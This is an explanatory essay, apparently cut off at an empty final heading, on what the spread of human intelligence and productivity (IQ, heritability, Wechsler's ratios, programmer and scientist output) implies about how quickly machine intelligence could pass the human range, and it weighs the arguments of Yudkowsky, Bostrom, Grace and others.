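# What human cognitive variation implies about intelligence beyond the human range

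## The question and the concepts it needs

Human cognitive variation is the spread among people in how well they reason, remember, learn and solve problems. Psychologists and geneticists study it mainly to explain why people differ. Some writers on genetics and artificial intelligence have also used it as evidence about how far intelligence could exceed that of the most intelligent people.

Some think the range of human intelligence, from a dull person to a genius, is a small part of what is possible. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended this view with a diagram that places a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. Others think the human range is wide, because the best people outperform ordinary ones many times over and machines have tended to take decades to get from ordinary human performance to the best. Still others think little can be inferred from human differences,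 because people would differ noticeably whether the human brain was easy or hard to improve on.

The last two views are compatible, and both appear in *The range of human intelligence*, an essay by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI. The essay compares the human range with the space below it and leaves aside how far possible intelligence extends above. The human range can be wide by that comparison and still have a great deal of room above it. Much of the disagreement is about what "wide" means, which depends on how one measures people.

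### The general factor and IQ

Psychologists measure cognitive ability with batteries of short tests: recalling digits, defining words, rotating shapes, completing patterns. Someone who does well on one of these tends to do well on the rest. Plomin and Deary (2014), in *Genetics and intelligence differences*, put the average correlation between two different tests at about 0.3. (At a correlation of 0, one score gives no clue to the other; at 1 it fixes the other exactly.)

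The general factor, or g, is a summary of these positive correlations. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) describes it geometrically, with each person as a point in a space that has one dimension for each test. If the tests were uncorrelated, the points would form a round cloud. Because they correlate, the cloud is stretched like a rugby ball, and a person's g score is their position along its long axis. According to Plomin and Deary, g accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in a diverse battery of tests, and narrower abilities and error account for the rest. It is fairly stable over a lifetime. In one group of people who took the same test at 11 and at 79, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.63. Because g is derived from differences between people, a population of identical minds would have no general factor, however intelligent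 they were.

An IQ score is a person's rank in a reference population, expressed on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of spread, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. IQ scores follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve on which about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the mean (85 to 115) and about 95 per cent within two (70 to 130). Roughly one person in 740 scores above 145, three SDs above the mean. Since the scale records rank, 145 is not 45 per cent more of anything than 100, and scores have no meaning beyond the range where there are people to rank. The scale is also fairly coarse. In the MIRI interview *Stephen Hsu on Cognitive Genomics*, Hsu doubted that the real-world meaning of g was precise to better than about 10 points.

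### Four meanings of "the size of the human range"

Take two people, one at IQ 100 and the other at IQ 145. How far apart are they?

The two people are very far apart in rarity, since half the population scores above the first and about one in 740 scores above the second. But rarity alone doesn't measure how far apart their mental performance is, because doubling everyone's performance would leave the ranks unchanged.

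Measured by output on tasks, the gap between the two people can be zero or enormous, depending on the task. Both can tell a cat from a dog, but the first may well score zero on a hard mathematics paper. AI Impacts cites one sitting of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. It also cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, which found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. AI Impacts grants that general ability may explain only part of such gaps, and that training, other skills and temperament may explain the rest.

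A single figure for output would also require weighting tasks against each other. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that every such weighting is arbitrary, since for any weighting there is an equally plausible one that gives a very different total. The objection is strongest when comparing people with machines, because among people, scores on different tests at least correlate.

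The biological difference between the two people's brains is small. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and intelligence in 18,426 members of UK Biobank, a large British health study. Pooled estimates from other samples range from 0.24 to 0.39. At a correlation of 0.276, people three SDs above the mean in intelligence would average only 0.83 SDs above the mean in brain volume, and about one in five people in the general population has a larger brain than that.

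Hsu's toy model of the genetics suggests the same conclusion. Suppose that 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, and that each has a common variant and a rarer one, with a frequency of 10%, that slightly lowers the trait. An average person then carries 1,000 unfavourable variants. The SD of that count is roughly the square root of 1,000, or 32, so someone three SDs above average in intelligence carries about 900, a net difference of 100 in 10,000. But the two people would mostly carry their unfavourable variants in different places, so they would differ at about 1,720 of the 10,000. Two people of average intelligence would differ at about 1,800, so by a simple count of genetic differences, an average person in this model is closer to the exceptional person than to another average person.

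The remaining measure is development effort, meaning how much more work it takes to build a machine that performs like the second person once there is one that performs like the first. AI Impacts offers no unit for this and relies on comparison with other distances, such as that from a mouse to a human. Chess programs, for example, took roughly forty years to climb from a modest amateur's rating of 1300 to a world champion's 2800. The effort needed to go from IQ 100 to IQ 145 would be harder to estimate, because an IQ score does not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. Language models can beat the human average on IQ tests, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, but may still make errors elsewhere that few people would.

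These measures matter because the arguments start from one and draw conclusions about another. People who think the human range is narrow usually start from the biological similarity of human brains and conclude that little engineering separates an average mind from a brilliant one. People who think the range is wide start from differences in what people produce. Two people can have similar brains and very different output, so the dispute is over what each side infers from these facts.

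### Heritability and additive variance

Genetics is relevant because relatives resemble each other in IQ roughly in proportion to the genes they share. Hsu gives correlations of 0.82 for identical twins raised together, 0.77 for identical twins raised apart, 0.47 for full siblings raised together, and 0.05 for unrelated children raised in the same adoptive family. In a much smaller sample of 139 twin pairs, *Genetic contribution to intrinsic functional connectivity underlying general intelligence* reports 0.78 for identical and 0.42 for fraternal twins.

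Such resemblances can be used to estimate heritability, the share of the variation in a trait, in a given population and environment, that is associated with genetic differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* sets out the simplest account, in which the variance of a trait (the square of its SD) is the sum of a genetic and an environmental part, V_P = V_G + V_E, and broad-sense heritability is V_G / V_P. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so doubling the difference between their correlations gives a quick estimate of the genetic share. For the 139 pairs, that is 2 × (0.78 − 0.42), or 0.72. This method assumes that both kinds of twin have equally similar environments and that the effects of genes add up. Douglas Falconer, the geneticist the formula is named after, rejected it because of the second assumption.

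Published estimates of heritability vary with the method and the test. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) cites 0.6 to 0.8 for general intelligence from studies of twins and siblings. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used UK Biobank's short reasoning test, reports only 0.41 from relatives and 0.33 from the whole genomes of unrelated people. Part of the drop comes from the test, which has 13 or 14 questions and on which the same person's scores on two occasions correlate at about 0.6. Random error counts as non-genetic variation, so it lowers the heritability estimate. Dividing 0.41 by 0.6 to correct for this gives 0.68, which is within the range from twins and siblings. The same correction raises the genome-based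 figure to about 0.55. That figure may still be lower because sequencing misses some genetic effects, and because the family estimates wrongly attribute some of the resemblance between relatives to genes.

None of these numbers applies to an individual, and none is fixed. Plomin and Deary report that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to 60 per cent in adulthood, and perhaps to 80 per cent later, although largely the same genes affect it throughout life. In *How Heritability Misleads about Race*, the philosopher Block (1996) imagines a million clones of one man growing up in very different homes. Their IQs would differ, but the heritability of IQ among them would be zero because they would have no genetic differences. Genes and environments also interact, so differences between people cannot be neatly divided into a genetic part and an environmental part.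 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a consensus among philosophers of biology, most of them following the geneticist Richard Lewontin, that heritability figures are misleading about the genetic causes of human traits.

Breeders use the idea more modestly, and most of this criticism doesn't apply to their use. They want to predict how much a population's average will change if they choose the parents. For that they need additive genetic variance, V_A, which is the part of genetic variation that comes from adding up the separate effects of variants. If each copy of a variant adds half a unit of height, its effect is additive. If one copy has the same effect as two, geneticists call this dominance. If the effect depends on variants elsewhere in the genome, they call it epistasis. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of variants, so parents reliably pass on only the additive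 part. Narrow-sense heritability is V_A / V_P. To predict the change in the average, breeders multiply this fraction by the difference between the chosen parents' average and the population's old average.

Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, reviewed data on livestock, laboratory animals and human twins and found that additive variance typically makes up more than half of genetic variance, and often nearly all of it. They also showed that genetic variance can be mostly additive even when genes interact strongly. In one of their models, a trait is high when two genes match and low when they do not, so each gene's effect depends on the other. If the rarer variant of each gene has a frequency of 10 per cent, 88 per cent of the genetic variance is still additive, but none of it is if both variants of each gene are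 equally common. Additive variance therefore describes a population with its present mix of variants, and does not show whether the effects would go on adding up in a genome unlike any that exists today. Much of the case for minds far beyond the human range depends on whether they would.

### Explaining differences and explaining levels

Heritability concerns what makes people differ in a trait, which may not be what causes them to have it. In Block's example, genes cause people to have five fingers on each hand, but the heritability of finger number is very low because most departures from five come from accidents or problems in the womb. A trait can also be highly heritable without being genetically determined. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because it correlated with a chromosomal difference.

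Block also borrows an example from Lewontin, in which two handfuls of genetically mixed maize seed from the same bag grow in different nutrient solutions, one uniformly good and the other uniformly poor. All the variation in height within each handful is genetic, but the difference between the two average heights is entirely environmental. For the same reason, high heritability within a group of people is no evidence that a difference between two groups is genetic.

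The average score of Dutch 18-year-olds on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test, rose by the equivalent of 21 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. Thirty years is far too short for genetic change on that scale. Genes could still have accounted for most of the differences in scores within any one year, while something else raised scores overall.

The distinction limits what any study of human differences can reveal about higher intelligence. A feature that every human brain shares, such as being made of nerve cells or having to fit through a birth canal, does not contribute to the variation among people. Its effect therefore does not show up in a correlation or a heritability estimate, even if it is the main limit on human ability.

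## Arguments from the similarity of human brains

The best-known argument for a narrow human range starts from how much human brains have in common. Yudkowsky made it in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, where he drew two scales of intelligence. The first, which he called parochial, runs from a village idiot to Einstein. The second places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and continues far to the right. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the second scale at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky reserves that region for minds such as a planet-sized computer. He admits that he took such minds from science fiction, and that fiction is not evidence.

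The reasoning behind the drawing has four steps:

1. Human brains share one design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their genetic differences amount to "engine tweaks".
2. The difference in design between a dull person and a brilliant one is therefore tiny beside the difference between a chimpanzee and a dull person.
3. So the human range is a narrow band on any scale of intelligence that also has room for animals and machines.
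4. So a machine that reaches the bottom of the band may soon pass the top.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the prediction about machines most explicitly. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) compares AI progress to a train that might not even slow down at "Humanville Station". In a talk that Haas (2015) quotes in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom described AI taking many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot, then passing the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

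Bostrom's book also uses the comparison to make a more modest point about bias. According to *Superintelligence 6* (2014), notes by Katja Grace of AI Impacts for a reading group on the book, Bostrom suggests that people may overlook progress in machines that all seem merely stupid to them, and so overestimate how hard the machines are to improve. Grace replies that this explains how easy progress could look hard, but gives no reason to think that progress will be easy.

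### How similar the brains are

A list of shared brain parts is not enough to show that two brains have the same design, because the same argument would apply to Einstein and a mouse. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog that published Yudkowsky's essay in 2008, pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum.

Evolutionary history is a better basis for the claim. In the same thread, Anna Salamon treated design effort and accomplishment as separate scales. She thought it obvious that chimpanzees and humans are much further apart than any two humans in design effort, because the genetic differences took immensely longer to evolve, but less obvious that this holds for accomplishment. Yudkowsky called this a fair point, though he doubted that the two scales would diverge as much as the commenters supposed.

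Brain volume is easier to measure than design effort, but it is a poor guide to differences in intelligence. Scott Alexander tried using it in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay for Slate Star Codex. In one sample of 46 men, brain volumes ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. The smallest brain in the sample was 450 cubic centimetres smaller than the largest and 550 larger than the largest chimpanzee's. Alexander wondered whether the village idiot might therefore be about as far from Einstein as from a chimpanzee. But brain volume correlates only weakly with intelligence among people, so the men with the smallest and largest brains were probably not the least and most intelligent. The novelist Anatole France reportedly had a brain of less than 1,000 cubic centimetres. Human brains also have about four times the volume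 of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), thinks that most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms.

Even when people agree on the numbers, whether one gap is "tiny beside" another can depend on whether they compare ratios or differences. Alexander gives the encephalisation quotient, which relates brain size to body size, as 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 against 2).

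Bostrom attributes the great leap in cognitive ability from apes to humans to "relatively minor changes" in the size and organisation of the brain. If minor changes can have such large effects, then the small differences among human brains do not guarantee that people have similar abilities. His account also gives some support to the idea that machines will progress quickly, since a little redesign might achieve a lot. But in that case machines would cross the human range quickly even though it was wide.

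### Better copies of the same design

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, accepts that human brains are very similar but rejects the conclusion about machines drawn from this. She argues that the most intelligent people could have better copies of the same brain design rather than a better design.

Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely crawl. The owner is also building a car, which is still slower than all of them. Since the cars in the yard are so similar, the owner expects the new one to be going very fast soon after it reaches two miles per hour. But a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to mend because the car already contains almost all the design work that a fast car needs. The home-made car contains none of that work, and Grace suggests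 that the equivalent improvement might take two centuries.

Grace and AI Impacts extend the comparison to the brain of a dead person. Shortly after death, a brain still has all its regions and nearly all its wiring. Its structure probably differs less from what it was an hour earlier, when the person was alive, than any two living people's brains differ from each other. Yet it can do nothing, so two brains can be almost identical in structure and still perform at opposite ends of any scale. The engineering conclusion fails in the same way. A pocket calculator outperforms a dead person at arithmetic, but nobody concluded from this that calculators were about to overtake living people.

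The example of a dead brain refutes the general rule that similar brains must perform similarly, but it doesn't show that healthy people differ because something in them is broken. Death stops every process in the brain at once, whereas a healthy person of low ability has a brain that works. The rocket cars would be a good model of ordinary differences in ability only if those differences came from many small faults that each partly impair the brain.

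Harmful mutations could be those faults. New ones arise in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If they cause much of the variation in intelligence, the amount of variation depends on how often they arise, how much damage each one does and how strongly selection acts against them. It does not depend on how hard it is to design a better brain, so the variation is weak evidence either way. Grace allows for one exception, if the damage from a typical mutation is closely related to the difficulty of a small improvement.

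This reasoning also limits how much the spread alone can tell us. Let m be the probability that harmful mutations alone would produce a spread as large as the real one. A spread this large would appear with probability at least m even if better brains were very hard to design, and at most 1 if they were easy to design. Observing the spread can therefore multiply the odds that improvement is easy by no more than 1/m. If m is one half, one-to-one odds become two to one at most. Grace thinks that, without further evidence, m shouldn't be very low.

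Alexander usually likes explanations based on mutations, but he thought this one left too much unexplained. Whatever makes people differ, the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. His tentative answer was that humans may be so far beyond other animals that even a badly impaired human stays well above a chimpanzee. He invented a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that started at zero and gained 4 points a year would match the chimpanzee after 5 years, but would take 37.5 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. Because Alexander made up the numbers, the example shows only that similar brains are compatible with a wide human range.

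### Tasks that most people fail

Differences in what people can do more directly challenge the idea that human intelligence falls in a narrow band. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a discussion post on the forum LessWrong, argues that in fields such as mathematics, theoretical physics, fiction, programming and music, the median practitioner is often much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. Its boldest claim is that in chess, the gap between former world champion Magnus Carlsen and the median person is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median person and a dull one.

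The post presents this figure as an intuition, and its meaning depends on the scale. AI Impacts puts chess ratings at around 800 for a beginner and 2800 for a world champion. If the median person plays like a beginner, they are 2,000 points below the champion. A gap one tenth as large would put the dull person 200 points below the median person, who would then score about 76 per cent against them on the usual rating formula. A gap one thousandth as large would be 2 points, making the two practically equal. That is believable if neither has studied the game, but in that case much of Carlsen's lead comes from practice. Comparing practitioners is fairer because they have all trained to some extent, although the best may also have trained the most.

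Some of the post's other examples are circular. It says that the median person cannot invent general relativity before 1920, solve the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous problems in mathematics) or settle other major open questions, and in that respect may be closer to a chimpanzee or a rock than to the best humans. But these tasks are famous because they lie at or beyond the top of human ability, and a task at the upper edge of any range, however narrow, will separate the best person from everyone else. If every adult could run 100 metres in between 10.0 and 10.1 seconds, nearly all of them would fail to run it in 10.001, and a test that recorded only success or failure at that time would make the fastest runner seem far better than the rest. Yudkowsky had made the same objection in the 2008 thread, noting that counting how often each mind had invented general relativity would produce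 as sharp a contrast as anyone wanted.

The objection rules out these examples but not the whole challenge, because it does not apply to tasks that everyone can do to some degree, such as recalling a list of words. On such tasks, researchers can measure how much better one person is than another by counting items or seconds.

A task or judge can also be sensitive to only a narrow range of ability. Yudkowsky writes that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot, but a chimpanzee can't follow either man's reasoning, so it would miss the difference no matter how large it was. In the thread he asked whether any natural scale from a non-human point of view, such as that of a chimpanzee or a vastly superior machine, would rank Einstein so highly. The two men might look alike to such a machine, but the chimpanzee might look much the same too.

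### Shared abilities and trained reasoning

The diagram fits some abilities better than others. One commenter on Overcoming Bias noted that if vision counts most, Einstein, a typical person and a chimpanzee are all close together. If language counts most, the chimpanzee is far behind the other two. If theoretical physics counts most, Einstein is far ahead and the typical person is level with the chimpanzee. The computer scientist Ernest Davis makes a related criticism in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that Bostrom's case for fast progress depends heavily on treating intelligence as a single quantity.

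Another commenter divided the abilities into those that everyone acquires without effort and those that depend on deliberate reasoning. Einstein and the village idiot both learned a language without lessons, understood other people's motives, and picked up the manners and taboos of their culture. In deliberate reasoning, the commenter guessed, the best people get more done in half an hour than an average person does in a lifetime. The guess is extravagant, but the commenter's explanation is plausible. Cultures took many generations to develop methods such as formal logic and controlled experiment, and mastering them requires a certain level of general ability. People who master them can solve problems that were previously out of reach, so a modest difference in g could grow into a much larger difference in what people can work out.

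Alexander proposes another explanation for how similar brains can perform very differently. The brain does very complex calculations to catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He compares this to a child with an expensive gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She can build a calculator out of blocks inside the game, but it performs only a few operations per second. People who are brilliant at chess or mental arithmetic may have found a way to use more of a capacity that everyone has.

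Defenders of the diagram can accept all this. If training and access produce the large gaps, the underlying brains may still be nearly the same, and Yudkowsky said in the thread that he wanted to measure what generates accomplishments rather than the accomplishments. He imagined a virus that killed enough high-IQ people to lower the distribution by one standard deviation. In his scenario, the next generation would still have physicists, including some people who would otherwise have managed a McDonald's. In the new world, they would have seemed bright from an early age and been educated accordingly.

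One commenter replied that it may not matter much to someone building an AI whether a gap comes from biology or from learned methods. It would matter if machines could pick up the learned methods almost immediately. Bostrom suggests that they might, since a machine that reads well could quickly absorb much of what people have written. Grace doubts that this would cause a sudden jump, because developers would probably have used that material before machines reached human level.

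The economist Robin Hanson extends the point about accomplishments to the gap between humans and other animals. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, also on Overcoming Bias, he observes that people with low IQs can't function at the top levels of society, and that there is no reason to think they lack a special brain architecture. He thinks human dominance over other species doesn't require a big architectural advantage either, because humans got culture first. If Hanson is right, even the gap between the chimpanzee and the village idiot, which the diagram uses for scale, is partly due to what each has inherited from its culture.

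### The space below and the space above

Yudkowsky's claim that human brains share nearly the same design holds up better than the rest of his argument. Evolution took millions of years to produce the differences between human and chimpanzee brains, and the brains of healthy people differ far less from one another. But this does not imply that people perform within a narrow range, because nearly identical brains can perform very differently.

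Machines might take a long time to cross even a narrow range of human intelligence. Davis agrees that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between man and mouse, but he denies that AI must take much longer to get from mouse to man than from average man to Einstein. One of his reasons is that the cognitive processes that made Einstein exceptional are rare, so researchers know less about them than about the processes all people share. This argument doesn't show that the crossing will be slow, but it removes one reason to expect it to be fast.

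A separate claim is that intelligence can extend far beyond Einstein's. Brundage (2015) reports in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. The similarity of human brains does not support this claim, because even if all people share one design, the best of them could be either close to or far from the limit of what any design can achieve.

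The case for intelligence beyond the human range therefore rests on other facts. *Plenty of room above us*, an online essay that repeats the village idiot comparison, argues that human brains are limited by how slowly neurons fire and by the size of skull that can pass through a birth canal. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky says that neurons fire 2 to 200 times per second and that nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He concludes that thought could physically run a million times faster, which would fit a year of thinking into 31 seconds. Davis answers that a faster machine only saves time, since a slower one could eventually do the same things. That is true in principle, but in practice a machine can't solve a problem that would take it a million years.

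A contributor to a 2013 exchange on Econlib argued from differences between people that intelligence could go beyond the human range. The contributor's first argument was that intelligence varies with brain size, and ten times as many neurons would be far outside the observed range. The second was that people carry different versions of the genes that affect intelligence, and someone with all the favourable versions would be much smarter than anyone alive. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, gives a reason to doubt the brain-size argument: whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. Bengio also suspects that the growing complexity of problems might keep both humans and machines from advancing past some point. The genetic argument depends on whether the effects of the favourable versions would keep adding up in a person who had them all.

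## Measured ratios between the best and worst human performers

A simple way to measure the human range on a task everyone can do to some degree is to divide the best performance by the worst. The psychologist David Wechsler, later known for his intelligence tests, did this with about ninety sets of data in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). The data covered physical and mental traits, and the samples ranged from about 200 people to nearly 100,000. Stephenson's 1936 review of the book describes Wechsler's method and gives some of the results.

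Wechsler ranked the people in each sample, took the 2nd and the 999th in every thousand, and divided the larger measurement by the smaller. Leaving out the most extreme person at each end prevented a single abnormal case or recording error from determining the ratio. For 96,239 American soldiers, these heights were 152.6 and about 195 centimetres, a ratio of 1.28.

| Measure | Ratio of 999th to 2nd person in 1,000 |
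|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning task (substituting symbols) | 3.81 |

The ratios are small, though they tend to be larger for more complex abilities. Wechsler inferred that people differ less than is usually believed. He thought that even a genius has only slightly more capacity than a superior person, but that this leads to a vast difference in what they achieve.

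The IQ figure is not a true ratio, because the scale has no real zero. On the modern scale, the 2nd and 999th people in a thousand score about 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5. If the test's publisher had set the mean at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two people would score 212 and 788, a ratio of 3.7. Ratios of body temperatures in Celsius have the same flaw. Temperatures of 36.3 and 37.75 degrees Celsius have a ratio of 1.04, but on the kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, they differ by only 0.5%.

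Seconds and correct answers have a true zero, but Stephenson pointed out that their ratios can depend on the test. His example was an intelligence test that University College London gave to about 400 applicants each year. The 2nd and 999th people in a thousand scored 50 and 400, a ratio of 8 to 1, although Stephenson put it nearer 10. Each question had a time limit, and the weakest candidates rarely finished one in time. Stephenson argued that a longer test would widen the gap, and that a broader range of candidates could raise the ratio into the hundreds.

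He was right that the ratio depends on the test, but it depends on the mix of questions, not on length alone. If both people kept up their pace, doubling the test's length would raise their scores from 50 and 400 to 100 and 800, which is still 8 to 1. Adding 100 questions that everyone can answer to the original test would make the scores 150 and 500, or 3.3 to 1. Adding 100 that only the stronger candidate can answer would make them 50 and 500, or 10 to 1.

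### Output at work

Jobs avoid part of this problem, since nobody designs them to spread people out. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) brings together studies that counted how much different workers produced in the same job. It corrects the SD of output for measurement error and for the narrower range of ability among people who already have the job. The corrected SD was about 19 per cent of average output in low-complexity jobs, 32 per cent in medium-complexity jobs and 48 per cent in high-complexity jobs. The percentages were considerably larger for sales jobs, which the paper treats separately.

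Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, interpret these figures by assuming that output is normally distributed, so a manager or professional one SD above the mean produces 48 per cent more than an average one. The table below extends the calculation to two SDs either side of the mean, with average output set at 100. Its last column instead assumes a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output is normally distributed. This distribution has a long right tail and no values below zero.

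| Job complexity | SD as % of mean | Output two SDs above and below, if normal | Ratio, if normal | Ratio, if lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 138 and 62 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Medium | 32 | 164 and 36 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| High | 48 | 196 and 4 | 49 | 6.2 |

The choice of curve hardly matters for simple jobs. For complex jobs, a normal curve implies that almost 2 per cent of workers have negative output, which is impossible when output is a count. The ratio of 49 to 1 is so high because the normal curve puts the output of the worst performers, which is the divisor, too close to zero. A ratio of about 6 to 1 is more believable, and it is still nearly three times the ratio for simple jobs.

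### Programmers

The most famous ratio of this kind comes from programming, as do some of the most careful attempts to correct it. In 1966, Grant and Sackman had twelve experienced professionals write and debug two programs, one to solve a maze and one to evaluate algebraic expressions. On one of the debugging tasks, the slowest person took 170 hours and the fastest took 6. Writers on software have quoted the resulting ratio of 28 to 1 ever since.

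The 28 to 1 ratio compares programmers who worked under different conditions, as Prechelt explains in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (1999). Some worked at an interactive terminal, while others had to submit their work and wait two hours for each result. Comparing only people who worked under the same conditions lowers the ratio to 14 to 1. Three of the twelve programmers had also used assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions and slow to write, and leaving them out lowers the ratio further, to 9.5 to 1. Dickey's *Programmer variability* (1981) adds that only eight of the twelve already knew the recommended language, and that one group had 4.6 times as much experience of interactive computing as the other. Each person was also debugging a program they had just written, so a careless programmer had a harder task.

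Even in a flawless experiment, the ratio between the best person and the worst grows with the number of people tested. Suppose that output is lognormal, with a standard deviation of 55 per cent of the mean. The best person would typically outperform the worst by about 5 to 1 in a group of 12 and by about 28 to 1 in a group of 1,000, even though both groups were drawn from the same distribution. Wechsler's method avoids this problem by always comparing the same two ranks.

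Prechelt prefers to split each group of people into a faster and a slower half and compare the typical person in each. He collected 1,491 measurements of working time from 614 people on 61 tasks. The typical person in the slower half took about twice as long as the typical person in the faster half, and the standard deviation of working time was about half the mean. These differences may be somewhat misleading, because in most of the experiments some people saved time by handing in worse work.

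Jørgensen (2023), in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, dealt with this by accepting only solutions of adequate quality. The study used four datasets, with 630 developers and 21 tasks in all, and defined productivity as one divided by the time taken. On average, the coefficient of variation (the SD divided by the mean) was 0.55. The top half of developers were 2.44 times as productive as the bottom half, and a developer at the 90th percentile was about four times as productive as one at the 10th.

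Part of this variation comes from the same developer doing well on one task and badly on another. Jørgensen attributes about 30 per cent of the variance to this in the summary, but 36 or 37 per cent in the detailed analysis. To remove it, Jørgensen reduces the coefficient of variation by 36 per cent, to 0.35. But the SD is the square root of the variance, so removing 36 per cent of the variance reduces the SD by only 20 per cent. The coefficient should therefore be about 0.44, which is close to the 0.48 that Hunter and colleagues found for complex jobs.

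We can roughly convert these results to Wechsler's scale. If productivity is lognormal with a coefficient of variation of 0.55, then among a thousand developers ranked from least to most productive, the 999th is about 19 times as productive as the 2nd on a given task. The ratio is about 11 if we count only the lasting differences between developers. Both ratios are well above the 3.81 for Wechsler's hard learning task, even though the developers had all chosen the work and learned to do it.

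Whether the best or the worst people stand out depends on the unit. Suppose three programmers need 5, 10 and 20 hours for the same job. Measured in hours, the slowest is further from the middle (10 hours against 5). Measured in jobs completed in 20 hours, they score 4, 2 and 1, and the fastest is further from the middle. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) looks at one task done in Java, where the times ran from 3.8 to 63 hours, or 17 to 1. The 90th percentile time was 3.7 times the median, which means that slow programmers took about four times as long as average. Third Bit instead concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones, which treats the 90th percentile of time as if it described a fast programmer.

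### Small advantages that multiply

Scientific output varies even more. Shockley's 1957 study, which AI Impacts cites for tenfold differences between researchers, counted the papers published by staff at laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven. The counts followed a lognormal distribution, with most people publishing very little and a few publishing many times the average. According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of *The Science of Science*, the same kind of distribution fits the output of more than three million authors in a database covering 1969 to 2004.

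Shockley explained this by treating a published paper as the result of eight steps. A scientist has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, have the determination to submit the paper, and make the changes that the journal asks for. If any step fails, there is no paper. Let p₁ be the chance of getting past the first step, p₂ the second, and so on. The rate of publication N is then proportional to their product:

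N ∝ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇ × p₈

The logarithm of N is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, so N tends towards a lognormal one. A scientist who is twice as good as a colleague at three of the eight steps, and equal at the rest, publishes eight times as much. One who is 10 per cent better at every step publishes about twice as much (1.1⁸ = 2.1), and one who is 50 per cent better at every step, about 26 times as much.

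The differences would be even larger if people who are good at one step tend to be good at the others. Suppose that someone one SD above average at a step is about 22 per cent better at it. If the steps were independent, someone two SDs above the mean on a logarithmic scale of output would produce about 10 times as much as someone two SDs below it. If the steps correlated at 0.3, the average correlation between cognitive tests, they would produce about 54 times as much. Wechsler could therefore have been right both that people differ modestly in each capacity and that geniuses achieve vastly more than others.

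A lognormal curve does not prove that this is how the differences arise. Productive people could also become more productive over time because they get better jobs, more assistants and more chances to learn. Jørgensen tested this on programmers by checking whether the gaps were wider among those with more experience. On most measures they were not, which counts against this explanation for programming. It may explain more in science, where well-known researchers attract students and collaborators.

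Paper counts are also a poor measure of what one person has done alone. The mathematician Paul Erdős wrote or co-wrote 1,475 papers, but he had 511 co-authors. *Productivity of a Scientist* notes that in some fields laboratory technicians have their names on hundreds of papers without getting credit for the ideas.

### How heavy the tail is

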